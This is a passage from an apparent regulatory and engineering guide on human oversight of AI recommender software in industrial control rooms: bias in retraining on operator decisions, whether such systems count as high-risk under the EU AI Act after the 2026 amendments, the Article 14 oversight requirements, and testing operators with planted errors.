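Records of what operators accept and reject can be poor labels for training the software. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, treating every accepted recommendation as right and every rejected one as wrong would mislabel 49 of them: the 30 wrong ones the operator accepted and the 19 right ones the operator rejected. Labelling every recommendation "right", without consulting the operator, would mislabel 50, only one more.

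Operators' mistakes also tend to follow patterns. If one shift has learned to avoid shutdowns because managers complain about lost production, it will keep rejecting recommendations to shut down. Software trained on those rejections would start to rank shutdown lower, and could spread that shift's habit to the whole plant.

Training only on rejections would introduce a different distortion, because the model would greatly overestimate how often its first choice was wrong and might begin to avoid sound recommendations. The software was wrong in 20 of the 39 rejected cases (51%), but in only 5% of all cases. Engineers who review only rejections can also overestimate how often the software is wrong.

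The record does not include the outcome of the action not taken. When the operator shut the reactor down, nobody learned what would have happened after switching. Operators are most likely to reject an action when they have seen signs that it would go badly, so these outcomes are not missing at random.

Suppose operators always shut down when the gas detector sounds and otherwise switch to the backup valve. The records then cover switching only when the detector is silent, where the expected loss from switching is 22,000 euros, compared with 52,000 euros across all upsets. Software trained on these records would underestimate the expected loss from switching by more than half, because the operators rejected the advice to switch in most of the cases where it would have gone badly. As operators get better at rejecting bad advice, the records will make the advice look safer.

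Retraining can have legal consequences too. Under the AI Act's definition, which CEN's draft adopts, a change can be a substantial modification if it affects the system's compliance or purpose and the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment. A company that retrains a high-risk system on its plant operators' decisions could therefore take on the provider's duties.

### A correction by weighting

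Statisticians have a standard method for data in which some outcomes are more likely to be missing than others. Inverse probability weighting gives more weight to the outcomes that had a small chance of appearing in the records. To estimate the average loss of an action a over N upsets, the engineer calculates

estimated loss(a) = (1/N) × sum over upsets where a was taken of [ loss / P(a taken | what the operator could see) ]

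The method needs some cases of the action in every situation. Suppose operators sometimes overlook the detector and switch valves in 20% of the upsets in which it sounds, but still always switch when it is silent. In 1,000 upsets, the detector is silent in 902 and sounds in 98, so the records contain about 922 cases of switching, about 20 of them while the detector was sounding.

The simple average loss over those 922 cases is about 28,000 euros. Weighting counts each of the 20 cases five times, because the chance of switching was one in five, and raises the estimate to the correct 52,000. But the weighted estimate depends heavily on a few cases; if there had happened to be ten such cases instead of 20, it would have been about 36,000.

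The calculation is valid only under certain assumptions:

- The record contains everything that influenced both the operator's choice and the outcome.
- Operators sometimes take the action in every kind of situation.
- The engineer can estimate the probability of each choice accurately.
- The recorded losses are correct, and the plant has not changed in a way that makes old cases misleading.

The first assumption is why the log needs to include what the operator saw as well as what the software used. If the log omits the detector reading, the engineer can calculate only that operators switch in about 92% of upsets. Every case then gets the same weight, and the estimate stays at 28,000 no matter how much data the engineer collects.

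The second assumption is hard to meet in a plant, because good operators should never switch valves while the detector is sounding. If they never do, the records contain no cases to weight. A company also cannot tell operators to take a dangerous action occasionally to collect data. It has to get the outcomes of such actions from a simulator or engineering calculations, and label them as estimates.

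Weighting works better when the company is choosing which decisions engineers review, because it sets each decision's chance of review itself. Engineers could review all 39 rejections and a random tenth of the 961 acceptances, then count each reviewed acceptance ten times. About three of the 96 sampled acceptances would be wrong, which gives an estimate of 30 wrong acceptances in total. The engineers' verdicts, based on the readings available at the time, could also replace the operators' clicks as training labels. The company should keep some reviewed cases out of the training data to check whether the new version performs better than the old one.

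### Learning from operators or judging them

A record detailed enough to help improve the software can also be used to judge operators. It shows how long each operator took, which displays they opened and how often they disagreed with the software, and a manager could easily use these measures to rank operators.

Such a table would be unfair, since an operator who works during start-ups faces harder decisions than one who works on quiet nights. It would also make the records less reliable. An operator who expects criticism for rejecting advice can accept it instead, or reject it and choose the code that seems easiest to defend. "A reading contradicts it" is safer to write than "No time to check", which might look like poor performance. The engineers would then investigate the instruments while the staffing problem continued. Operators might also open displays they have no time to read, to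 leave evidence of a check.

Aviation has dealt with a similar conflict. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation that removes names from reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 protects aviation workers from employer reprisals over incidents they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

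A 2001 Danish law required air traffic controllers to report incidents and protected those who did from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international aviation safety group. Because the law also made reporting compulsory, the increase can't be attributed to protection alone. The figures also don't show how accurate the reports were.

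These systems mainly protect what people choose to report, whereas a recommender logs every decision whether or not the operator wants it to. Airlines' programmes for analysing flight recorder data are a closer comparison. In many of them, analysts cannot identify the crews, and only a gatekeeper, often a pilots' union representative, can contact a crew to ask what happened.

A plant could copy that arrangement. The engineers who study the records would see "operator 17" instead of a name, and someone outside the operators' line of management would keep the list matching numbers to names. In a crew of five, the shift rota may reveal who operator 17 is, so the company also needs a rule against using the records for discipline or pay. Exceptions, such as sabotage or knowingly disabling an automatic protection, should be few and written down in advance. A court or an accident investigator may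 demand the records, so the company cannot promise complete secrecy and should tell operators this before they write anything.

Managers are responsible for safety and cannot ignore evidence that an operator is dangerous. But live records are poor evidence of an individual's skill, since most operators will meet only a handful of wrong recommendations in a year. Simulator tests with planted errors give everyone the same conditions, and an operator who does badly can train and try again. A company can use these tests to decide who is fit for the job and reserve the live records for finding out what went wrong.

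Data protection law supports the same separation. Logs that identify operators are personal data, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts using such data for purposes incompatible with the one it was collected for. In Germany, works councils also have a say in introducing technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and courts interpret this to include devices merely capable of such monitoring. Companies should be especially careful about adding software that scores operators from the logs, because monitoring workers this way can itself make an AI system high-risk.

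## Which industrial systems must have human oversight by law

The AI Act's duties to assign overseers and keep logs apply only to high-risk AI systems, so a company first has to find out whether its ranking software is one. The software has to fit one of the Act's categories to count as high-risk, even if a wrong recommendation could injure people in a chemical plant.

### Two routes to high-risk status

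Article 6(1) covers AI in products that fall under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on pressure equipment, lifts and medical devices. It applies when the AI system is a safety component of such a product, or is itself the product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks that it meets the law. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas. Critical infrastructure and employment matter most to industrial companies.

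The main guide to both routes is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But in its summary, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte expects national authorities to follow the guidelines closely.

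The European Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version of its guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems by early December 2026. Its service-desk page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, presents a draft that was open for comment until 23 July. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. The draft predates the July amendment of the Act, so parts of it no longer match the law.

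Classification starts with the system's intended purpose, the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission would still treat a system as high-risk if the provider excluded high-risk uses in its terms of service but promoted them elsewhere. If a company sells a language-model assistant for "all plant operations" and demonstrates it handling a gas leak, the company would struggle to argue that the assistant is only for searching manuals.

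A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person approves its recommendations. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement does not change the system's purpose or where companies use it. The law requires oversight because a system is high-risk, so a provider cannot avoid that status by promising oversight.

### The new definition of a safety component

Software in a product or in critical infrastructure has to be a safety component to be high-risk. The European Union's Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the definition of this term in July 2026. Under Article 3(14), a component of a product or of an AI system qualifies in either of two ways:

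- It fulfils a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property.
- Its failure or malfunctioning endangers people's health and safety or property.

The explanation of "safety function" is new, but both tests were already in the Act. In Recital 7, part of the amending regulation's introductory statement of reasons, lawmakers explain that the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk. Under this recital, a system has no safety function if its provider intends it solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience.

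The amendment also added paragraphs 1a and 1b to Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, optimisation and similar functions, but paragraph 1b overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

The recital and Article 6(1a) differ on user assistance, which affects ranking software. In the recital, "non-safety related" describes only quality control, so a provider could argue that user assistance never counts as a safety function. In the article, it also describes user assistance, so helping an operator with a safety problem is not excluded. EU courts do not let a recital override an article, which favours the article's narrower exclusion.

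Paragraph 1b does not mention property, although Article 3(14) still includes damage to it. A literal reading of paragraph 1b would exclude an optimiser whose failure could wreck a compressor without endangering anyone. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so a court may not settle the question for years.

### Why a recommender can fall on either side

The provider of the software in the hypothetical upset could argue that the software only assists the operator. It compares costs in euros, and nothing in the plant changes until the operator acts. Automatic protections work regardless of the software's ranking. On this view, a wrong ranking is bad advice that a competent operator can reject.

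An authority could reply that the software is meant for upsets, when much of the operator's job is to avoid harm. A provider that includes explosions in the loss table, as the formaldehyde team did, has designed the software partly to avoid them. That looks like a safety function, even if the provider markets the software only for efficiency.

The provider may find the second test harder to avoid. The European Commission counts incorrect outputs, including false negatives, and late outputs as failures. Endangerment includes keeping a product in an unsafe state or preventing a protective response. Following the software's first recommendation during a leak could have both effects.

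The Commission illustrates this test with software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the software is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because a mistake would only leave people cold or with a higher bill. But the gas-appliance software controls the flame directly, whereas a recommender can do harm only through an operator.

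The dispute therefore depends on how well the operator protects the plant from the software's mistakes. The draft requires the danger to be more than theoretical but sets no minimum probability. The life-support experiments showed that people often follow wrong advice they could have checked, so a provider that relies on the operator as the safeguard should have better evidence than a sentence in the manual telling operators to verify every recommendation. Results from simulator tests with planted errors would be a good start.

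### Software that belongs to a product

A safety component is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it belongs to a regulated product. The European Commission gives two examples close to plant work, both of AI that acts directly on the equipment. One is part of equipment for explosive atmospheres, where it monitors gas concentrations and triggers a shutdown. The other predicts a runaway rise in pressure and starts protective measures.

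AI supplied separately from the product, as an add-on, a software update or a remote service, can also qualify. But a chemical plant contains many products from different suppliers, and software that ranks actions for the whole reactor feed may not be a component of any of them. The EU's Pressure Equipment Directive covers vessels and assemblies that a manufacturer sells, but one of its recitals excludes equipment that a user assembles on its own site, as in industrial installations. This could be a large gap for control-room software, and the draft's examples do not address it.

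The product must also need a third-party assessment. Some laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. In the Commission's view, the AI can still be high-risk if the manufacturer chooses that option. The amended Article 43(3) confirms that a manufacturer does not have to choose an outside assessor just because the AI is high-risk. Under the new Article 6(1c), a third-party assessment required only for other risks, such as radio interference, does not meet this condition.

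The oversight rules for products may still change. Regulation 2026/1744 lets the Commission limit certain duties where product law already gives equal or better protection, and requires it to specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The duties it may limit include the provider's duty to design a system for human oversight, but not the deployer's duties under Article 26, which include assigning people to carry out that oversight.

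### The move of machinery

Pumps, compressors and robots often count legally as machinery. Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A of Annex I to the AI Act, so high-risk AI in machinery would have had to meet the Act's requirements directly. Lawmakers moved machinery to Section B to avoid overlaps with the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. For products in Section B, the AI Act still determines which AI is high-risk, but most of its duties do not apply.

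The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that lawmakers have empowered it to adopt. The new requirements must reflect those the AI Act sets for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI are available, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act.

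The provisions that the delegated acts must reflect cover system design, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but do not include Article 26. A manufacturer of an AI-controlled compressor will therefore have to make human oversight possible, but the plant that buys it may have no duty under the AI Act to name a competent overseer. Workplace law could still require one in practice.

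The draft guidelines still treat machinery as part of Section A, so a company should not use them to work out its duties.

### Critical infrastructure

Annex III lists AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical production is not on the list. The European Commission counts the production, refining and treatment of natural gas as gas supply, but leaves out the oil sector. It also leaves hydrogen out of electricity supply.

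The draft sets a narrower test for critical infrastructure than for products. A safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for instance by detecting a dangerous situation, finding worn parts, preventing or limiting physical harm, or supervising another safety system. Systems that only support, inform, organise or optimise do not qualify. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the result as a narrow gateway.

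This test is hard to reconcile with the Act because it excludes almost all systems that are safety components only because their failure is dangerous. Article 6(1b), which lawmakers added after the draft appeared, makes such systems safety components throughout the Act. The final guidelines may therefore have to cover more systems than the draft does.

Under the draft, the system is also high-risk only if the company using it is a critical entity, meaning that a member state has identified it as one under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The directive gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify these entities. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one network company and not at its smaller neighbour. A company may keep its status confidential and use its purchase contract to require compliance with the high-risk rules.

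This condition is also open to challenge. The directive defines critical infrastructure by whether an essential service needs it, and identifying the companies that run it is a separate step. Annex III uses the word "critical" only for digital infrastructure, so a court could decide that a gas or electricity company does not need to be a critical entity.

The draft gives examples on both sides of the line.

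| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Warning the control centre of a likely outage, so that the operator can switch loads |
| Gas | No example | Predicting a pipeline's maintenance needs while separate safety systems keep working |
| Water | Acting as a pressure sensor in a monitoring system | No example |
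| Heating | No example | Patrolling a heating plant with robots that can detect problems but not act on them |
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting the load on a network |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without triggering any changes |

The two electricity examples are hard to tell apart because both systems detect a problem and leave the decision to a person. The Commission considers the outage warning harmless because it is one precaution among several, does not act by itself and cannot cause an outage if it is wrong. That reasoning covers false alarms but not outages the system fails to warn about, and an operator may have come to depend on its warnings. The part of the draft on products, however, counts false negatives as failures.

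The outage example also takes into account that a person makes the decision, although the draft's general part says human involvement doesn't affect classification. A provider of ranking software will probably cite the example, while an authority will probably cite the general rule.

The draft also tells companies to consider whether a backup system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. An automatic relay that disconnects an overloaded line fits that description well, but an operator who might not notice a wrong recommendation is a much weaker backup.

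Article 6(3) also exempts Annex III systems that do only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. A recommender is unlikely to qualify because, under the draft, a system that produces a specific recommendation on a case plays a decisive role and is not merely preparatory. A system that provides general background information could still qualify, so software that finds the right page of the procedures has a better chance than software that ranks the actions. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

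### A person who cannot overturn the output

An operator may have the right to reject a recommendation but too little time or authority to do so. The European Commission comes closest to addressing this problem in its chapter on employment, where it counts a system as one that "makes decisions" if the person who formally takes them relies significantly on its output.

Two examples of high-risk systems are an AI that sets drivers' pay at a ride-hailing company and one that a public administration uses to assign teachers or doctors to posts. The ride-hailing company has human oversight on paper, but in practice the algorithm alone determines pay and appeals rarely change the result. The administration's staff rely on the system to finalise assignments, even though appeals are possible.

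The infrastructure chapter has no similar example, and does not discuss an operator who has 12 seconds to check a recommendation. Under the general rule, having such an operator does not determine whether the system is high-risk. But a company that relies on the outage example, in which the software only adds to the operator's options, should be able to show that the operator really has other options. If the operator cannot reject the advice in practice, the software in effect controls the action, and a software failure is more likely to endanger someone.

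### Software that evaluates workers

A control-room system can also be high-risk because of how it uses data about operators. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers AI intended to make decisions on working conditions, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to personal behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. It applies in every industry, including the chemical industry.

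The Act refers to systems that "monitor and evaluate", but the European Commission reads these as alternatives, so systematic monitoring alone could be enough for a system to qualify. The Commission's examples of behaviour include punctuality, compliance with workplace rules and declining tasks. An AI module would probably qualify if it scored operators by how often they reject recommendations or gave the best shifts to those who respond fastest. A log of rejections kept so that engineers can improve the software has a different purpose and does not necessarily qualify.

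The draft exempts systems used only for safety or to protect property, and systems that show their findings only to the worker. An AI system that privately shows an operator the message "you have not opened the gas detector display" could therefore be exempt. If the message also goes to a manager preparing the annual appraisal, the company can no longer rely on either exemption.

Point 4(b) does not apply to a simulator test with planted errors if a trainer marks it without AI. If AI marks the test and the result affects promotion or whether the operator keeps the job, the draft would treat the system as high-risk. The company could argue that it tests operators purely for safety, but this argument becomes weak once the scores affect pay or careers.

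Buying the scoring module separately may not keep the ranking software out of the high-risk class. The Commission assesses AI modules together if the provider has configured them to serve a high-risk purpose jointly. A company that wants them assessed separately should make sure the ranking software does not supply data for the scores. The exemption for limited tasks does not cover profiling, which includes using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's performance at work.

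### Dates and systems already in use

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Under Article 111(2), providers and deployers of a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date must follow the Act's rules only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is intended for public authorities, they must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

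Recital 39 of Regulation 2026/1744 extends this exemption to later copies. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a model before the date, it can keep selling that model afterwards as long as the design stays unchanged. A gas network that buys a ranking system in 2029 could therefore receive software exempt from the oversight requirements because another network bought the first copy in 2027. Buyers should ask for the date of the first sale and a list of later changes.

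An earlier recital of the AI Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, so not every update ends the grace period. Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen would not end it, but connecting the gas detector to the ranking model might, because that changes how the system works out its advice. The grace period therefore gives companies a reason to leave old software alone even when a change would make it safer. A company should not put off such a change to keep the grace period, since its other safety duties already apply.

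### Three cases

The hypothetical chemical plant's ranking software is probably not in the high-risk class if the plant bought it separately for its control room, because chemical production is not in Annex III and the software may not be part of any regulated product. This is uncomfortable because wrong advice during a leak would meet the danger test in Article 3(14).

The answer changes if the manufacturer of the pressure equipment supplies the software as part of that equipment. The system is then probably high-risk from August 2028 if the equipment needs a third-party assessment and wrong advice could make the equipment unsafe. Calling the software an "operator assistant" would make little difference, because the test in Article 6(1b) is based on the danger. If the software also scores night-shift workers for managers, it is high-risk under the employment heading from December 2027, whoever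 supplied it.

A grid operator's system is harder to classify. Suppose a national transmission company, which its member state has identified as a critical entity, uses software like GridOptions to rank plans for relieving overloaded lines. If the company plans a day ahead and automatic relays protect the lines independently, the software resembles the outage warning that the draft excludes from the high-risk category. If the software recommends which areas to disconnect during an emergency, it supports decisions on load distribution and grid stability, which the draft treats as high-risk.

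Software that does both should count as high-risk, because the provider intends it for both uses. The company would need to comply from 2 December 2027 unless the grace period applies, as it could for a tool already in use. Even for the day-ahead version, the company should write down which protections work without the software and test that they do, because its case for staying outside the high-risk class depends on them.

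The pipeline maintenance tool is the clearest case of a system that is not high-risk. Suppose it analyses pressure and vibration data from a natural gas pipeline and recommends which section to inspect first. The draft excludes an almost identical gas tool from the high-risk category because it does not directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems work independently. McCann FitzGerald also lists the draft's example as not high-risk.

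But the draft also counts detecting a need for maintenance as a safety function if neglecting that maintenance could directly endanger the pipeline and people. The tool comes closer to meeting this description if the company stops its regular inspections and sends crews only to the places the tool flags. The same tool used on an oil pipeline would fall outside Annex III, although a missed crack could still cause a serious accident.

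### Major-hazard and workplace safety law

A company whose software is not high-risk still has duties under other safety laws. The EU's Seveso III Directive (2012/18/EU) covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. It does not mention AI or require anyone to oversee a recommender, but it does require the operator of such a site to have a safety management system that covers staff roles and training, operating procedures, alarm management and the planning of changes. An operator that installs software to recommend responses to alarms would find it hard to justify leaving that software out of the system.

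The US rule on process safety management is more specific about people, requiring operating procedures to state when an emergency shutdown is necessary and to assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. If the invented plant were in the United States and covered by this rule, the company could not let the software decide when to shut down.

EU workplace law gives workers some authority to act on their own. Under Directive 89/391/EEC, employers must assess risks and consult workers about the safety effects of new technology. Employers must also ensure that workers who face serious and imminent danger, and cannot reach their superior, can take appropriate steps to avoid its consequences. Workers must not suffer any disadvantage for this unless they acted carelessly or negligently. An operator would have a good claim to this protection if they heard a gas alarm, could not reach their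 manager and shut down the reactor against the software's advice.

Directive 2009/104/EC, on work equipment, generally requires a deliberate action on a control made for that purpose to start equipment. It requires the same for a significant change in speed or pressure, unless the change poses no hazard to workers or is part of the normal cycle of an automatic device. Stop controls must take priority over start controls. These rules do not require the operator to consider the advice, so an operator could comply by pressing "accept" without reading it.

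### Nuclear and aviation rules

The European Commission leaves AI used as a safety component in nuclear energy production out of Annex III because other EU and treaty rules govern nuclear safety. AI in the ordinary electrical parts of a nuclear power station could still be included. Under the EU's nuclear safety directive, the licence holder has prime responsibility for safety and cannot delegate it. National regulators and individual licences determine what this means for control room staff.

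US nuclear rules have long been more explicit. Only licensed operators and supervised trainees may handle a reactor's controls, and a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the plant is operating. Other equipment that can affect the reactor's power may be used only with a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. The US regulator has been revising its rules under a presidential order of May 2025, so companies should check the current text. The traditional rules allow software to advise, but only a licensed operator could press an "accept" button that changed reactor power.

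Aviation, like machinery, is in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Regulation 2026/1744 requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account in more aviation rules. For now, the main protection is the general rule that the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft.

Despite that authority, EU rules require pilots to immediately follow a collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb or descend, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Regulators can demand this because the system does one narrow task and they have tested it thoroughly, and because a pilot who stops to think may collide with another aircraft. They do not have the same grounds to trust software that ranks responses to many different plant upsets.

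### Guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several allied countries published joint guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and applies whether or not the AI Act would treat a system as high-risk.

It keeps people responsible for functional safety and recommends a person in the loop for important decisions. It warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, and advises companies to have a way to run the process without AI. It also strongly advises against letting language models make safety decisions in these environments. A system like *OperAItor*, in which a language model writes the plan, would therefore need an operator or an independent safety system to make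 the final decision, even in a plant where the AI Act does not require one.

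## Testing an arrangement against the AI Act's oversight requirements

If the ranking software is high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what human oversight of it must achieve. Article 14 is mainly a design rule for the provider, while Article 26 requires the deployer to assign competent people, so an audit of a control room has to cover both. The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties, but *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged.

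### Effective and proportionate oversight

Article 14(1) requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The article gives no measure of effectiveness, but 14(2) sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Those risks do not include lost production or damaged equipment, so a plant cannot show compliance through lower financial losses alone. It needs to show that operators avoid the actions that could hurt someone.

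The same paragraph covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Given the life-support experiments, a provider should treat it as foreseeable that a busy operator will accept the top recommendation without reading it, and should plan for this.

Under Article 14(2), oversight matters most where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness. This suggests fixing the software before relying on people to compensate for it. In the invented upset, the provider could connect the gas detector to the ranking model, so that shutdown ranked first whenever the detector sounded. The expected loss from always following the list would then fall from 52,000 euros to about 27,600.

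Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The ranking software has little autonomy, because the operator carries out the action, but a wrong action could injure people and the operator has only minutes to decide. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a forecast that appears before the operator confirms an action, and the plant company could put a second person at the console during start-up. Good evidence would be a risk file that lists each dangerous upset, the time available and the measure meant to deal with it, rather than a general statement that a human remains in the loop.

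### The five abilities

Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act doesn't mention ranked lists, so the second and third columns are an interpretation.

| Ability | What the ranking software should provide | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A list of the causes, actions and readings it uses, and a warning when a reading is missing or out of date | Overseers can name upsets it cannot diagnose, and notice a frozen reading in a test |
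| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Examples of its past mistakes, and a way to practise with wrong recommendations | Results of tests with planted errors |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Expected losses, and the reading that would change the order | Overseers can explain the figures and say when another action would be better |
| (d) Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | One-click rejection, editable values, and ordinary controls that work without the list | Operators reject wrong advice in the simulator without asking permission |
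| (e) Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | A control that removes the ranking and leaves the trends and alarms | A crew stops the software during a simulated upset and finishes by hand |

Interpretation is easy to overlook because the numbers look simple. An operator could read "52" beside an action as 52% confidence when it means an expected loss of 52,000 euros. Asking ten operators what the number means would take an afternoon and reveal any such misreading.

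A provider that builds on another company's language model may find it hard to explain its system's limits. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for hiring software. The Act entitles the company that builds the final product to only high-level information about the model, while the fuller technical documentation goes to the authorities. A provider of ranking software in this position can ask for more information in its contract. It can also run the finished product on upsets with known causes and report which ones the product gets wrong.

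### Actions that nobody can undo

In a plant, the differences between disregarding, overriding and reversing an output depend on what has already happened to the process. The three are almost the same when the output is a shortlist of job applicants, because a recruiter can change the list.

An operator who disregards the recommendation to switch valves leaves the backup valve closed. The flow to the reactor keeps falling, so doing nothing else can also be dangerous. To override the recommendation, the operator takes a different action, such as shutting down. To reverse it after switching, the operator closes the backup valve again, but this doesn't recover the liquid that has already escaped. Reversal also carries its own risks, since it cuts off the reactor's feed if the main valve really has failed.

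Reversal prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time for the equipment to respond < time until harm

In the invented upset, the gas detector sounded at 02:14:20 and the operator ordered a shutdown at 02:14:51. If the operator had switched valves at 02:14:10, liquid would have flowed through the backup valve into the leaking line for 41 seconds before the shutdown order, and even a well-designed "undo" button would not bring that liquid back.

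Article 14(4)(d) joins the three options with "or", so it probably doesn't require every physical effect to be reversible, which would be impossible. But if an action causes harm faster than the operator can respond, the provider cannot rely on reversal, and the check has to come before the valve moves. A small change to a nitrogen setting is different because the operator may have several minutes to reverse it while the tank pressure is still within limits.

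The stop function in Article 14(4)(e) raises a similar problem because it applies to the AI system. Stopping the ranking software doesn't change the state of the reactor, which is unsafe during an upset. The plant needs a separate emergency shutdown with a different label and colour, so that nobody presses "stop" on the ranking display thinking it shuts down the reactor. The software should also clear the list when it stops, since an operator might follow old advice left on the screen. If the software can send commands to equipment, the provider has to decide in advance what happens to a valve that is half open when the software stops.

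### The draft standard on human oversight

CEN's draft standard prEN 18229-3 is entirely about human oversight, and its table of contents covers many of the same problems. The part on risk management starts with identifying risk scenarios and a "reaction timeframe". For the invented plant, that would be the time between the flow alarm and when a leak could hurt someone. Other headings cover cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, "overload and conflict", and the review of oversight assignments. An obvious case for review would be a supervisor whose duties have grown since the company first assigned them to oversight.

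The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. In a plant, a process engineer could review last week's recommendations, the software could alert the supervisor when its readings conflict, and the operator could watch the process throughout. Only alerts and continuous monitoring could help during a process upset.

Another heading covers the limits of residual risk for measures that deployers carry out. These limits could matter a great deal to plant companies, because without them a provider could leave a serious danger in the software and just instruct the companies to be careful.

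Awareness of automation bias and testing for it have separate headings, which suggests that the drafters did not treat a warning as a test. Both fit on one page of the draft, while the requirements for remote biometric identification take up three, so a plant probably won't find a ready-made test procedure there. Disregarding, overriding, reversing and moving to a safe state also have separate headings. The headings don't distinguish requirements from recommendations, so a company can't rely on them as a list of duties.

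The document was still a draft in early December 2026, as far as public listings show. The German standards body DIN published the English version on 7 August and took comments until 7 October, according to CEN's draft listing at DIN. The scope statement in BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The document is not specific to any sector, so a company that only uses ranking software will have to work out many of the details for its control room. A parallel international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on the same subject. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists that draft's comment period as ending in February 2026.

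Following prEN 18229-3 does not yet create a presumption of conformity with Article 14. The European Commission has so far cited a different standard in the Official Journal, EN 18286 on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first published standard in support of the AI Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its citation to 14 October 2026. A provider may well advertise that it follows EN 18286, but that would be evidence about how it runs its organisation, not about whether operators catch wrong recommendations.

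How these standards are developed is in dispute. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for a more open process.

### Spain's guideline

AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has published a non-binding guideline on Article 14 that companies can use in the meantime. It came out of a Spanish pilot project in which companies and authorities worked through the Act's requirements together. The current version, dated 10 December 2025, predates the July amendment. It also refers to a single draft standard for logging, transparency and human oversight, although CEN now has a separate part for oversight.

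The guideline's most useful suggestion is a "forced error" mode. The provider builds in a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training to see whether people notice. In AESIA's example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose because of abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the error, mark it and enter the correct dose. In an equivalent test at the invented plant, the system would recommend switching valves while the simulated gas detector is sounding, and the operator would have to reject the advice and order a shutdown. Requiring the correct action makes the test stricter than counting rejections, since an operator could reject the advice and then choose something just as bad.

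AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real error. This is consistent with the argument against planting false recommendations in a working control room.

For high-risk systems, the guideline usually recommends that a person approve each action. It discourages letting the system act first with the option for a person to reverse the result later, because some effects are hard to reverse. This advice is sensible for valves, but the guideline sets no minimum time for the approval. Baum and Laux's argument about gates implies that an operator who approves everything within two seconds adds very little. AESIA also wants the system to record the action it proposed and the action the person finally took, and companies to have a continuity plan for when somebody switches the system off.

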